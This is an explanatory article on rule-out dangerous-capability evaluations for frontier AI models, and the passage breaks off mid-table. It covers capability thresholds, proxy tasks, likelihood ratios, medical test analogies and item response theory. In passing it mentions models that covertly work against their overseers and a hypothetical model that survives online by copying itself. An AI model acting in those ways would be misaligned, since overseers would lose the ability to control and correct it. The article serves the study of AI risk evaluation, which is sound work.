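# Rule-out capability evaluations and what they say once an AI model passes them

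## What is a rule-out evaluation, and what does it mean to pass one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) run these tests before release, and since 2023 several have promised stronger safeguards for models that prove dangerous enough. Many of the tests are rule-out evaluations. A rule-out evaluation consists of tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, so a model that fails them probably lacks the ability. For a few years, developers could justify releasing most models on that basis. Newer models succeed at many of the tasks, and success is much harder to interpret than failure.

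### Capability thresholds and safeguards

Much of what makes a model useful to a vaccine researcher or a network engineer would also make it useful to an attacker. To reduce that risk, developers can filter what a model will answer, restrict who may use it, and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that these measures are often costly and can hold back beneficial uses. Developers therefore want to know when a model has become dangerous enough to need them.

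Developers usually set a capability threshold, the level of real-world dangerous ability at which they have said they need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reaching it triggers a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make, obtain and deploy such weapons. The threshold is based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023.

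Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a given capability level. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and legislation in California, New York and the European Union later built on the idea. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the arrangement by separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still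 lists each capability threshold beside the corresponding mitigations.

### Why proxy tasks stand in for the threshold

A capability threshold describes what could happen in the world, and no test score corresponds to it directly. One example is helping an amateur build a bioweapon that meaningfully increases the harm they could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that before anyone can test for this, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Those decisions take an enormous amount of threat modelling, which means describing who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. Even once the terms are defined, the direct test would be to give amateurs a model and see whether they build the weapon, which would be unethical.

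The nearest substitute is a trial in which people attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of the process, some with a model's help and some without. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, rates such simulations as the most direct measure of risk widely available. It also calls them extremely resource-intensive and says developers probably cannot run one for every model. The trials are not fully realistic either, because a well-organised study gives its participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

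Anthropic attributes part of its uncertainty about weapons risks to restricted access to information, which limits its understanding of threat actors and of how a model's abilities would translate into real-world danger. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it runs no tests of its own and relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance.

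*Safety Cases* (2024), a long treatment of how a developer might justify releasing an advanced AI system, describes how to design a rule-out evaluation. The developer starts from an unacceptable outcome, lists the strategies a model or its user could use to cause it, and designs safe, easier "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. In one example, a model survives on the internet by earning money and copying itself until it has accumulated significant resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using a browser and no human help. A model that cannot do this is nowhere near supporting itself, but success shows little more than the ability to complete a sign-up page.

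Proxy tasks come in several formats. Some are multiple-choice exams, some are long jobs that the model works through with software tools, and some call for written answers that specialists then grade. In every format the score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. (Expert elicitation, the practice of collecting probability estimates from specialists, is a different thing despite the name.)

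### The rule-out line and the rule-in line

The rule-out line is the score below which an evaluator treats a capability as absent. Evaluators set this line so that a model should reach it well before reaching the capability threshold.

One reason for the gap is that developers cannot test all the time. If the line sat exactly at the threshold, a model could go past both between one round of tests and the next, with no safeguards ready. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes leaving a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Models can also get better after their release, as users find new ways to prompt and equip them. The same paper cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning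 and other techniques. Finally, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

Developers often base the cutoff on how well human experts perform. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a novice with a model's help performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, a developer can take that as evidence that an important obstacle to causing harm remains. On one virology exam, for example, Anthropic sets the cutoff at 22.1%, the average score of the experts who took it. A model that matches virologists on an exam might still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory, so a cutoff at expert level leaves some margin below the threshold.

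A model passes a rule-out evaluation when it succeeds at tasks that a dangerous model would also succeed at. Passing is also called crossing the line, which means scoring above it. Unlike a car passing a crash test, a model passing a rule-out evaluation either weakens the case that it is safe or leaves that case unchanged. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that might covertly work against their overseers, accordingly counts a model "not passing" the capability tests as evidence of safety. Anthropic uses the word in the same sense when it writes that its models "pass most tests we can run quickly and easily" in biology. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but it adds that these tests alone do not make a strong case that the risk is high.

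Showing that a model has reached a capability threshold takes a rule-in evaluation, a test on which a high score is itself strong evidence that the model has reached it. Such tests set a higher bar and require reliable success. Anthropic classes most of its evaluations as rule-out and warns that when a model crosses a rule-out line, the test can no longer exclude the capability but does not establish it either. Even after a rule-in result, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination based on all the evidence.

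One Anthropic test has both lines. The company's long-form virology tasks are two multi-step exercises that a model carries out with software tools, and full success requires it to get every subtask right. Anthropic divides the scores into three zones:

- Below 50%, the result rules out the ASL-3 capability.
- Above 80%, the result rules it in.
- Between the two lines, the result calls for additional evaluation.

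A developer has reason to stop worrying about this threshold for now if its model scores 30%, and to assume the model has crossed it if the score is 85%. A model that scores 65% has passed the rule-out evaluation, but that score doesn't justify either conclusion, so the developer needs other evidence, such as trials with human participants or experts probing the model by hand. A model can also score above the upper cutoff on one task and below it on another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with scores of 0.9 and 0.79.

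Few tests have an upper line as explicit as this one. If an evaluator sets only a rule-out line, the middle zone has no upper limit, so the evaluator needs more evidence after a score of 95%, just as after a score of 55%.

Crossing the rule-out line is different from saturation, which happens when models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A model that scores 60% on the virology tasks has crossed the line, so the test can no longer rule out the capability, but it can still distinguish that model from a stronger one that scores 75%.

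A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change someone's estimate of whether an AI model is dangerous. It is the probability of that result if the AI model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the AI model is not. The odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Some analysts also build quantitative risk models, which combine many separate quantities to estimate how likely or how large a harm is. A key risk indicator is a measurable result, often a benchmark score, that determines one of the quantities in a risk model.

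### The inability argument

A low score matters because it supports an argument that the model is safe. Operators in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The simplest safety case for an AI model is the inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. *Safety Cases* states a strong version of this claim, that the model is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction.

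The argument depends on several claims. It assumes that a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, has found the strategies that could lead to disaster and has designed proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry them out. It also assumes that the model fails these tasks even after developers train it on demonstrations of how to succeed, and that such training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people and systems it stands in for. The test score directly supports only the claim that the model fails the tasks, and the other claims need separate support.

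The argument is attractive because if a model cannot do the harm, it matters much less whether its filters hold, whether someone steals its weights, or what the model would do if left to itself. *Safety Cases* rates the argument strong on practicality, because developers can run the tests without new research, and potentially strong as evidence, if the model falls well short of being able to do the harm.

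*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (November 2024) found that developers were "relying primarily on inability arguments" to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first formal safety cases for frontier models to do the same. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes companies as treating low benchmark scores as their justification for release without quite saying so. Anthropic, by contrast, made this reasoning explicit in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, and otherwise required stronger safeguards to be in place.

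The argument that a model is safe because it is weak stops working as models get stronger, as its proponents recognized early. *Safety Cases* rates it weak on scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that the argument requires it to lack. Some of the tests stopped supporting the argument long before any model was that capable. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, was released in July 2024. By September, Transformer reports, OpenAI's o1-preview model scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

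## Why does a low score reassure when a high score settles so little?

OpenAI's o1-preview came close to human experts on LAB-Bench's questions about faulty laboratory instructions. This removed one reason to think the model harmless, but it did not show that the model could guide an amateur through making a weapon. An amateur would need help with faulty instructions, but would also need to choose the right instructions, obtain materials and do the work by hand, and the questions covered none of those steps.

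### Necessary tasks and sufficient ones

Rule-out evaluations consist of tasks that are necessary for a dangerous capability, meaning that every model with the capability can do them. A model that can't do them therefore lacks the capability. For example, if no model could guide an amateur without being able to correct laboratory instructions, then a model that can't correct them can't guide the amateur. Passing would show that a model has the capability only if the tasks were also sufficient, meaning that every model that can do them has the capability. Otherwise, a model below the capability threshold might also pass. The eye test for a driving licence similarly identifies some people who shouldn't drive, without showing that everyone else can.

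A low score is reassuring only on the assumption that a model must be able to do the tested tasks to cause the dangerous outcome. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that this assumption is false if the model could cause the outcome by a route the testers did not anticipate. They think testers could in principle justify the assumption for misuse by people, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that no human would take and that don't require the tested skill.

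*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same logic to hacking. Its proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The template counts the tasks as adequate if a model's failure to reach the required score implies that the hacking risk in question is not a concern. Elsewhere it defines proxy tasks more loosely, as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. Correlation alone would not support the inference, because a model could do badly on the tasks and still have the ability, just as some short people play basketball very well even though height correlates with skill.

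The imbalance is greater because most dangerous projects have many necessary steps. A model that fails at any one of them can't complete the project, but succeeding at one doesn't show that it can do the rest. *Safety Cases* is more optimistic about what success shows, stating that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a model performs an array of proxy tasks. Tasks that are each necessary can together be sufficient, so this would be right if the array covered every difficult step under realistic conditions, but not if it consisted of a few easy tasks like opening an account on Mechanical Turk.

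A high score shows that a model can do the tested task. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on the model's abilities, and add that it is unclear how far a skill shown in one context carries over to another. They also argue that a low score cannot set an upper bound, because testers may have failed to draw out the model's best performance. The disagreement over low scores is about how often testers miss an ability that a model has. If they rarely do, a low score is strong evidence that the ability is absent, though never proof.

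### Righetti's argument

The researcher Luca Righetti presents the asymmetry as a series of tests and objections in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an August 2024 post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*. Righetti imagines the head of an AI company who needs to know whether a new model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon.

The first evidence comes from quizzes. Models already scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, but a sceptic can reply that the answers are on the internet, so the company asks scientists for questions that a search engine won't answer. The UK AI Safety Institute had run such a test, and leading models matched biology PhD students who had an hour per question and unrestricted internet access. The sceptic can still object that the test measures only knowledge. Laboratory work also takes detailed plans that someone has to adapt to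 the available equipment, and a new procedure often fails a few times before it works.

The company therefore tries questions about what to do when a procedure goes wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had just written questions of this kind for LAB-Bench, and models scored well below PhD-level researchers. At this point the company can release its model. However much the model knows about viruses, it probably won't be much help to an amateur if it can't deal with real procedures. This is the only stage at which the head of the company gets a fairly clear answer, and the answer comes from a failure. (Even then there was a catch, which Righetti notes: the human experts could use tools and the models could not.)

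Righetti then supposes that next year's model passes, as o1-preview nearly did within weeks. The answer to the original question becomes "maybe", because an amateur may not know how to describe a problem to the model, as an expert would, and may lack the hand skills to act on the reply. Someone who has never used a pipette might measure tiny volumes wrongly or contaminate the tip, and learning to avoid such mistakes often takes months. The company could also set amateurs real laboratory tasks, giving some the model's help and others only the internet. Even if the model helps, a sceptic can object that the virus in the trial was mild and easier to make than anything frightening, that most terrorists have no professional laboratory, and that they would still have to acquire materials and plan an attack.

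Righetti calls the pattern "one-directionality". A model that fails is probably safe, while a model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous.

Some of the sceptic's objections are weaker than others. The one about hand skills assumes that an attacker has nobody to learn from, but many people have spent a month or two in a laboratory, and an attacker could be one of them or pay one for lessons. The sceptic also has fewer objections left after each stage of testing. After a successful laboratory trial, for example, the sceptic can no longer say that the model merely repeats facts from the internet.

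Some doubt remains after every stage, though, and because safeguards are costly, a company that waits for proof of danger will keep releasing models without them while the danger is uncertain. Righetti warned that as soon as 2025 or 2026, models might match experts on every existing test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. Righetti wanted companies to agree in advance on much harder tests. In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI concluded in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk of Developing Bioweapons?* that existing evaluations did not fully address the most sceptical positions.

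### The asymmetry in numbers

In practice a low score never quite excludes danger and a high score usually raises suspicion a little, so it helps to work with probabilities. To use made-up figures, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model would score below the rule-out line 2% of the time, perhaps because the testers missed some of its ability, and a harmless model would do so 60% of the time.

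In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. Among the dangerous models, 4 score low and 196 high. Among the harmless ones, 480 score low and 320 high. So only 4 of the 484 low scorers (0.8%) are dangerous, compared with 196 of the 516 high scorers (38%).

Bayes's theorem gives the same answers with less counting. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

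- **Low score:** the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.60 = 1/30. The odds fall to 0.25 × 1/30 = 0.0083, a chance of 0.8%.
- **High score:** the likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.40 = 2.45. The odds rise to 0.25 × 2.45 = 0.61, a chance of 38%.

Statisticians often express the strength of evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, traces this "weight of evidence" to the statistician Good. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The low score provides 4.9 bits of evidence that the model is harmless, while the high score provides 1.3 bits of evidence that it is dangerous.

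Even if the tasks were perfectly necessary, so that every dangerous model crossed the line, a high score would be only slightly stronger evidence of danger. The likelihood ratio would rise from 2.45 to 2.5, because 40% of harmless models would still cross the line. The ratio can never exceed one divided by the share of harmless models that succeed. A high score is convincing only when harmless models tend to fail the tasks, but designers of rule-out evaluations choose tasks because a dangerous model would need to be able to do them.

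The asymmetry comes from this choice of tasks, and other kinds of safety test can have the opposite one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 10,000 or to half as many. A clean result carries only 0.04 bits of evidence for the lower rate, because the tester should expect no harmful answers in either case. A single harmful answer is more informative, carrying 0.96 bits for the higher rate. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 3.8 bits, because a model with the 1% rate would rarely produce one. A low score on a rule-out evaluation is strong evidence for the same reason, since a dangerous model would very rarely get one.

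### What changes as models improve

Harmless models also get better at the tasks. A new model may know far more biology than its predecessor and still be unable to get an amateur through the practical work. Suppose 95% of harmless models now score high, up from 40%, while 98% of dangerous models do. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03 and raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 20.5%.

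The table shows the stages in between. Every row assumes that, before the test, the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 98% chance of crossing the threshold.

| Harmless models that cross | Likelihood ratio of a high score | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.45 | 38% | 0.8% | 0.19 bits |
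| 60% | 1.63 | 29% | 1.2% | 0.10 bits |
| 80% | 1.23 | 23% | 2.4% | 0.04 bits |
| 95% | 1.03 | 20.5% | 9.1% | 0.003 bits |

The chance of danger after a high score falls from row to row because the score distinguishes less and less between dangerous models and harmless ones, not because the models are becoming safer. Low scores also become less reassuring. In the last row, only 44 models in 1,000 score below the line, and 4 of those are dangerous, so a low score leaves a 9% chance of danger, up from less than 1%.

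The last column of the table shows how much a developer can expect to learn from the test, measured as a reduction in entropy. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. For a probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which comes to 0.72 bits when p is 20%. If 40% of harmless models cross the line, the developer's uncertainty after the test averages 0.53 bits, with each result weighted by how often it occurs, so the test removes 0.19 bits. If 95% of harmless models cross, the developer learns almost nothing, because the test removes only 0.003 bits, about one sixty-sixth as much.

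*Phantom Evidence* calls this effect "denominator collapse". The numerator of the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result if the claim is true, stays the same, while the denominator, the chance of the result if the claim is false, grows until the two are nearly equal. Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming. If a method of attack draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the method also works on 85% of safe models, five failed attacks together provide only 2.92 bits, and if it works on 90% of them, any number of failed attacks provides no evidence. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a method's value, because it omits how often the method works on safe models. A developer makes the same omission by reporting that a model scored 90% on a dangerous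 capability evaluation without reporting how harmless models score.

Running more tests of the same kind is a poor remedy. With a likelihood ratio of 2.45, two independent high scores would raise the developer's estimate from 20% to 60%. With a ratio of 1.03, reaching 50% would require 45 of them. Real tests are also far from independent, since a model trained on a lot of biology will tend to do well on all the biology exams.

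### The first crossing and the later ones

The first time a model crosses a rule-out line matters a great deal, because the developer loses the reassurance that a low score would have given. In the worked example, the chance of danger is 0.8% after a low score and 38% after a high one, about 46 times as much. Even if a high score were no evidence either way, the chance would stay at the original 20%, which is still far too high to argue that the model is safe because it is incapable.

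A 38% chance is well short of proof, but it can be enough to act on if the harm would be bad enough to justify the cost of the safeguards.

High scores from later models carry little information. Once 95% of harmless models succeed, a developer can predict the result before running the test, so another high score is no reason for fresh alarm or for relaxing. If the developer already gives a model a 38% chance of being dangerous, the estimate for a stronger successor should not start again from 20%. If it starts from 38%, the successor's own high score raises it only to 38.7%. The successor may well be much more dangerous than that, but the developer will need other evidence to find out.

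### A medical comparison

Medicine has long had tests of this kind. When doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a lung artery, they often start with a D-dimer blood test. NIHR's *Rapid blood test helps exclude pulmonary embolism for low risk patients* explains that the test measures a protein that appears in the blood when clots break down, so a low level makes a clot unlikely.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. For patients at low or intermediate risk, *Current Challenges in Diagnosis of Venous Thromboembolism* reports that D-dimer has a sensitivity of 99% (with a margin of 98% to 100%) and a specificity of 45% (40% to 51%). So 1% of patients with a clot get a low result, as do 45% of patients without one, which is close to the 2% and 60% in the worked example. The likelihood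 ratio is about 1/45 for a low result and 1.8 for a raised one.

According to Creager's *Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (2026), the current guidance for American doctors, fewer than 10% of patients assessed for an embolism have one. If the chance is 10% before the test, a low D-dimer lowers it to about 1 in 400, and a high one raises it to about 1 in 6. According to de Wit's summary of the guideline, *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, a low result rules out an embolism in patients at low or intermediate risk, so they don't need a scan. After a high result, doctors still need imaging to make the diagnosis, usually a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs.

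The guideline limits this use of D-dimer to patients whose chance of an embolism is below 50% before the test. The limit makes sense because a patient who started at 50% would still have a 2.2% chance after a low result, slightly more than the 2% of missed cases that Creager gives as the accepted maximum. How much a low score on an AI evaluation reassures also depends on the starting point. If the developer in the worked example had put the chance of danger at 60% instead of 20% before the test, a low score would have left it at 4.8%.

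A positive D-dimer result also tells doctors little when most people without a clot test positive. Der Sahakian, Claessens and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of D-Dimers to Rule Out Venous Thromboembolism Events across Age Categories*, found that among 1,004 emergency patients, specificity fell with age while sensitivity stayed very high. Yıldırım, Bektaş and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, report an extreme case. Among 979 patients aged 50 or over, the standard cutoff had a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 4.0%. A raised result had a likelihood ratio of 1.04, so it moved the chance of an embolism only from 16.5% to 17.0%, almost exactly what happens when 95% of harmless models cross a rule-out line. The study probably makes the test look worse than it is in ordinary use, because it included only patients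 who had a scan. Doctors often skip the scan when D-dimer is low, so the study would have missed many patients without an embolism who had low results.

After a raised D-dimer, the doctor can order a scan, and a positive scan is definitive. AI developers have no comparable test to follow a high score. The nearest equivalent is a trial in which novices do laboratory work with a model's help, but it is slow and doesn't answer several of the sceptic's objections.

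Scans also let researchers adjust the blood test's cutoff. In COVID-19 patients the usual cutoff had a specificity of only 7.5%, according to *Using Quantitative D-Dimer to Determine the Need for Pulmonary CT Angiography*, a study of 426 people. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.89 micrograms per millilitre increased specificity to 28% while still catching every clot. A cutoff of 1.28 increased it to 58% but missed a few. The researchers could measure this trade-off because they knew which 79 patients had clots. AI evaluators have no such group of confirmed dangerous models, so they can't tell how many a higher rule-out threshold would miss.

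Nobody can measure the 2% in the worked example, because that would take a collection of models known to be dangerous. The rate at which harmless models score high is easier to estimate, because evaluators can test older or smaller models that they are confident fall short of the threshold. If 95% of those models score high, the likelihood ratio of a high score cannot exceed about 1.05, even if every dangerous model does too.

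## Why can the test not say how far past the line a model is?

In the worked example, models were either dangerous or harmless, but dangerous models can differ a lot from one another. Once a model has crossed a rule-out line, its developer needs to know whether it is past the capability threshold and, if so, by how much. The distance matters because a model far beyond the threshold may need much stronger safeguards than one that has only just reached it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had one threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It expected models past the higher threshold to need "significantly stronger safeguards". A high score on a rule-out evaluation is weak evidence that a model is past the threshold, and often no evidence of how far past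 it is.

### Upper and lower bounds

We can treat a model's ability as a single number, with the rule-out line at 0 and the capability threshold at 1. Real ability is more complicated, since a model might be good at virology and bad at planning, but one scale is enough to show the problem. We can also assume that the test is error-free, so a model crosses the line exactly when its ability is above 0.

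A low score then means that a model's ability is below 0, at least one unit short of the threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know how far below. A high score means only that the model's ability is above 0, so a model at 0.1, which is well short of the threshold, gets the same result as a model at 5, which is far beyond it.

The height bar at a fairground ride has the same limitation. If the bar is set at 120 cm, a child who fits under it is shorter than that, but someone who doesn't fit could be 125 cm or 190 cm tall, and the attendant would need a tape measure to find out.

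A developer needs a lower bound of at least 1 to show that a model is past the threshold, and also an upper bound to show how far past it is. Crossing the rule-out line gives a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound. More careful testing wouldn't help, because the test in this example is already perfect.

### The same result in two generations

Suppose the abilities of one generation of models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the line is at 0 and the threshold is at 1, half of the models cross the line and 16% also cross the threshold. So 32% of the models that cross the line are past the threshold (0.159 ÷ 0.5). If a developer knows only that a new model belongs to this generation, a high score should raise its estimate of the chance that the model is past the threshold from 16% to 32%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, close to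 the ratio in the earlier example where 40% of harmless models scored high.

A later generation has the same spread but a mean of 1.5, so 93% of its models cross the line and 69% are past the threshold. Among those that cross, 74% are past the threshold (0.691 ÷ 0.933), so seeing a model cross the line raises the developer's estimate that it is past the threshold from 69% to 74%.

If one model from each generation crosses, the two have the same result but very different risks. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which is what the developer believed before the test. The table adds an earlier and a later generation, and its last column gives the chance that a model is far beyond the threshold, with an ability above 2.

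| Mean ability of the generation | Models that cross the line | Past the threshold, before the test | Past the threshold, after crossing | Ability above 2, after crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2.3% | 14% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 69% | 74% | 33% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 84% |

A model that crosses the line might have a 1% or an 84% chance of being far beyond the threshold, depending on its generation, and the test doesn't help the developer narrow this down. Crossing rules out every ability below 0 and raises the chances of all the others by the same factor, so the proportions among models past the threshold stay the same. In the generation with a mean ability of 0, 14% of the models past the threshold have an ability above 2, whether we count all models or only those that cross. In the generation with a mean of 1.5, the share is 45% in both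 cases. The developer therefore learns a little about whether a model is past the threshold, but nothing about how far past it would be if it is.

The developer can learn something about the generation from the results of several models. If ten models all cross the line, the mean is very unlikely to be 0, because with a mean of 0 all ten would cross only about once in a thousand times. With a mean of 1.5, all ten would cross half the time. With a mean of 3 or 5, all ten would almost certainly cross, so the developer can't tell those two means apart without evidence from outside this test.

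### Tasks that every model solves

The example so far has recorded only whether a model crossed the line, but most real tests also give a score. The score helps to measure ability as long as different models get different scores, but it stops helping once they all solve nearly every task. Similarly, if every pupil gets full marks in an examination, the teacher can't tell which of them is best, or how much harder an examination any of them could have managed.

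Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that grew up around human examinations, explains this one task at a time. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models. Each task, or item, has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The item's information is

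I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the discrimination and P is the model's chance of solving the item. The more information an item has, the more precisely the answer pins down the model's ability.

An item gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of solving it, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. The information falls towards zero as success becomes certain, because a fully predictable answer adds nothing. If the discrimination is 1, an item gives 0.25 units of information for a model that solves it half the time and 0.0099 for a model that solves it 99% of the time. About 25 of the near-certain items are therefore needed to give as much information as one uncertain item.

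The useful items therefore change as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model gaining ability over 50 stages of training and calculated the information in each question of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Very easy questions had the most information at the start and very difficult ones at the end. The same happens with tests of behaviour. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models eight benchmarks that mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and tells the truth. Before analysing the results, they removed the items on which every model got the same result, because those could not distinguish between the models.

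A score can still distinguish between models somewhat past the line. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. On average, a model with an ability of 1 solves about 44 of them and a model with an ability of 2 solves about 49, so the test separates these two fairly well. But a model with an ability of 3 gets a perfect score 88% of the time, and a model with an ability of 4 does so 98% of the time, so a perfect score is very weak evidence that a model's ability is 4 rather than 3.

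The more able a model is, the more likely it is to solve every task, so the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Analysts get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about how abilities are distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for instance, assume a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With that prior, a perfect score on the 50 tasks gives an estimated ability of 2.0. The same score gives 2.4 if the assumed mean is 1.5, and 3.2 if it is 3. So even with a full set of scores, the estimate for a model that solves every task depends heavily on the prior.

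Many items in real benchmarks give little information about the ability of the strongest models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated item information at five ability levels, from the weakest model's to the strongest's. The information fell almost to zero for a large share of items, and the problem was worst at the lowest and highest levels. Part of the drop came from treating each item's difficulty as exactly known, and averaging over the plausible difficulties largely avoided it.

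Combining many tests doesn't help much if most of them are too easy. In April 2026 Anthropic used item response theory to place about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on a single scale. Most of the benchmarks were below the level of its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, which made the estimate of that model's ability less certain. Anthropic called the supply of benchmarks at the frontier a bottleneck.

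Rule-out evaluations are likely to run into this problem early because of how difficult their designers make the tasks. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to decide at what level a capability becomes dangerous, then test at that level and within a margin of it. Most tasks in a rule-out evaluation are below that level, so they reveal the most about models near it and much less about models well past it.

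*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that models can pass human level on a benchmark and still differ measurably from one another. A developer may therefore be able to rank its models for some time after they cross a line set at expert level, but it is harder to work out from a model's rank how far past that line it is.

### The kernel-optimisation task

Some tests avoid the ceiling by having no maximum score. In one, Anthropic's kernel-optimisation task, the model has to speed up a kernel, which is a small program that carries out one of the basic calculations needed to train or run an AI model. The score is the speedup, so a kernel that runs in a hundredth of the original time scores 100. Anthropic set its line at 100 and used the task to help rule out that a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work.

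Anthropic estimated that an expert would need 1 hour to achieve a speedup of 4 times, 8 hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times. By this estimate, the later gains are much harder to get, since going from 4 to 200 takes 7 more hours and going from 200 to 300 takes another 32.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 427 times in February 2026. The conversion from speedup to hours of expert work stops at 40 hours, so this result represents more than 40 hours, but nobody can say how much more. Extending a straight line through the last two points gives about 81 hours. If the hours instead grow by a constant percentage with each extra unit of speedup, the result is about 309 hours. Both curves fit those two points equally well. A typical expert might also never reach 427 times, however long they worked, because the hardware limits how fast any kernel can run.

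The measurement also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts. Opus 4.6's best result was 427 with an experimental scaffold, equivalent to more than 40 hours of expert work, but only 190 with Anthropic's standard scaffold, equivalent to slightly less than 8 hours.

Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5 give results for other models. Each speedup below is a model's best with the standard scaffold.

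| Claude model | Best speedup | Equivalent expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 252× | Between 8 and 40 hours |
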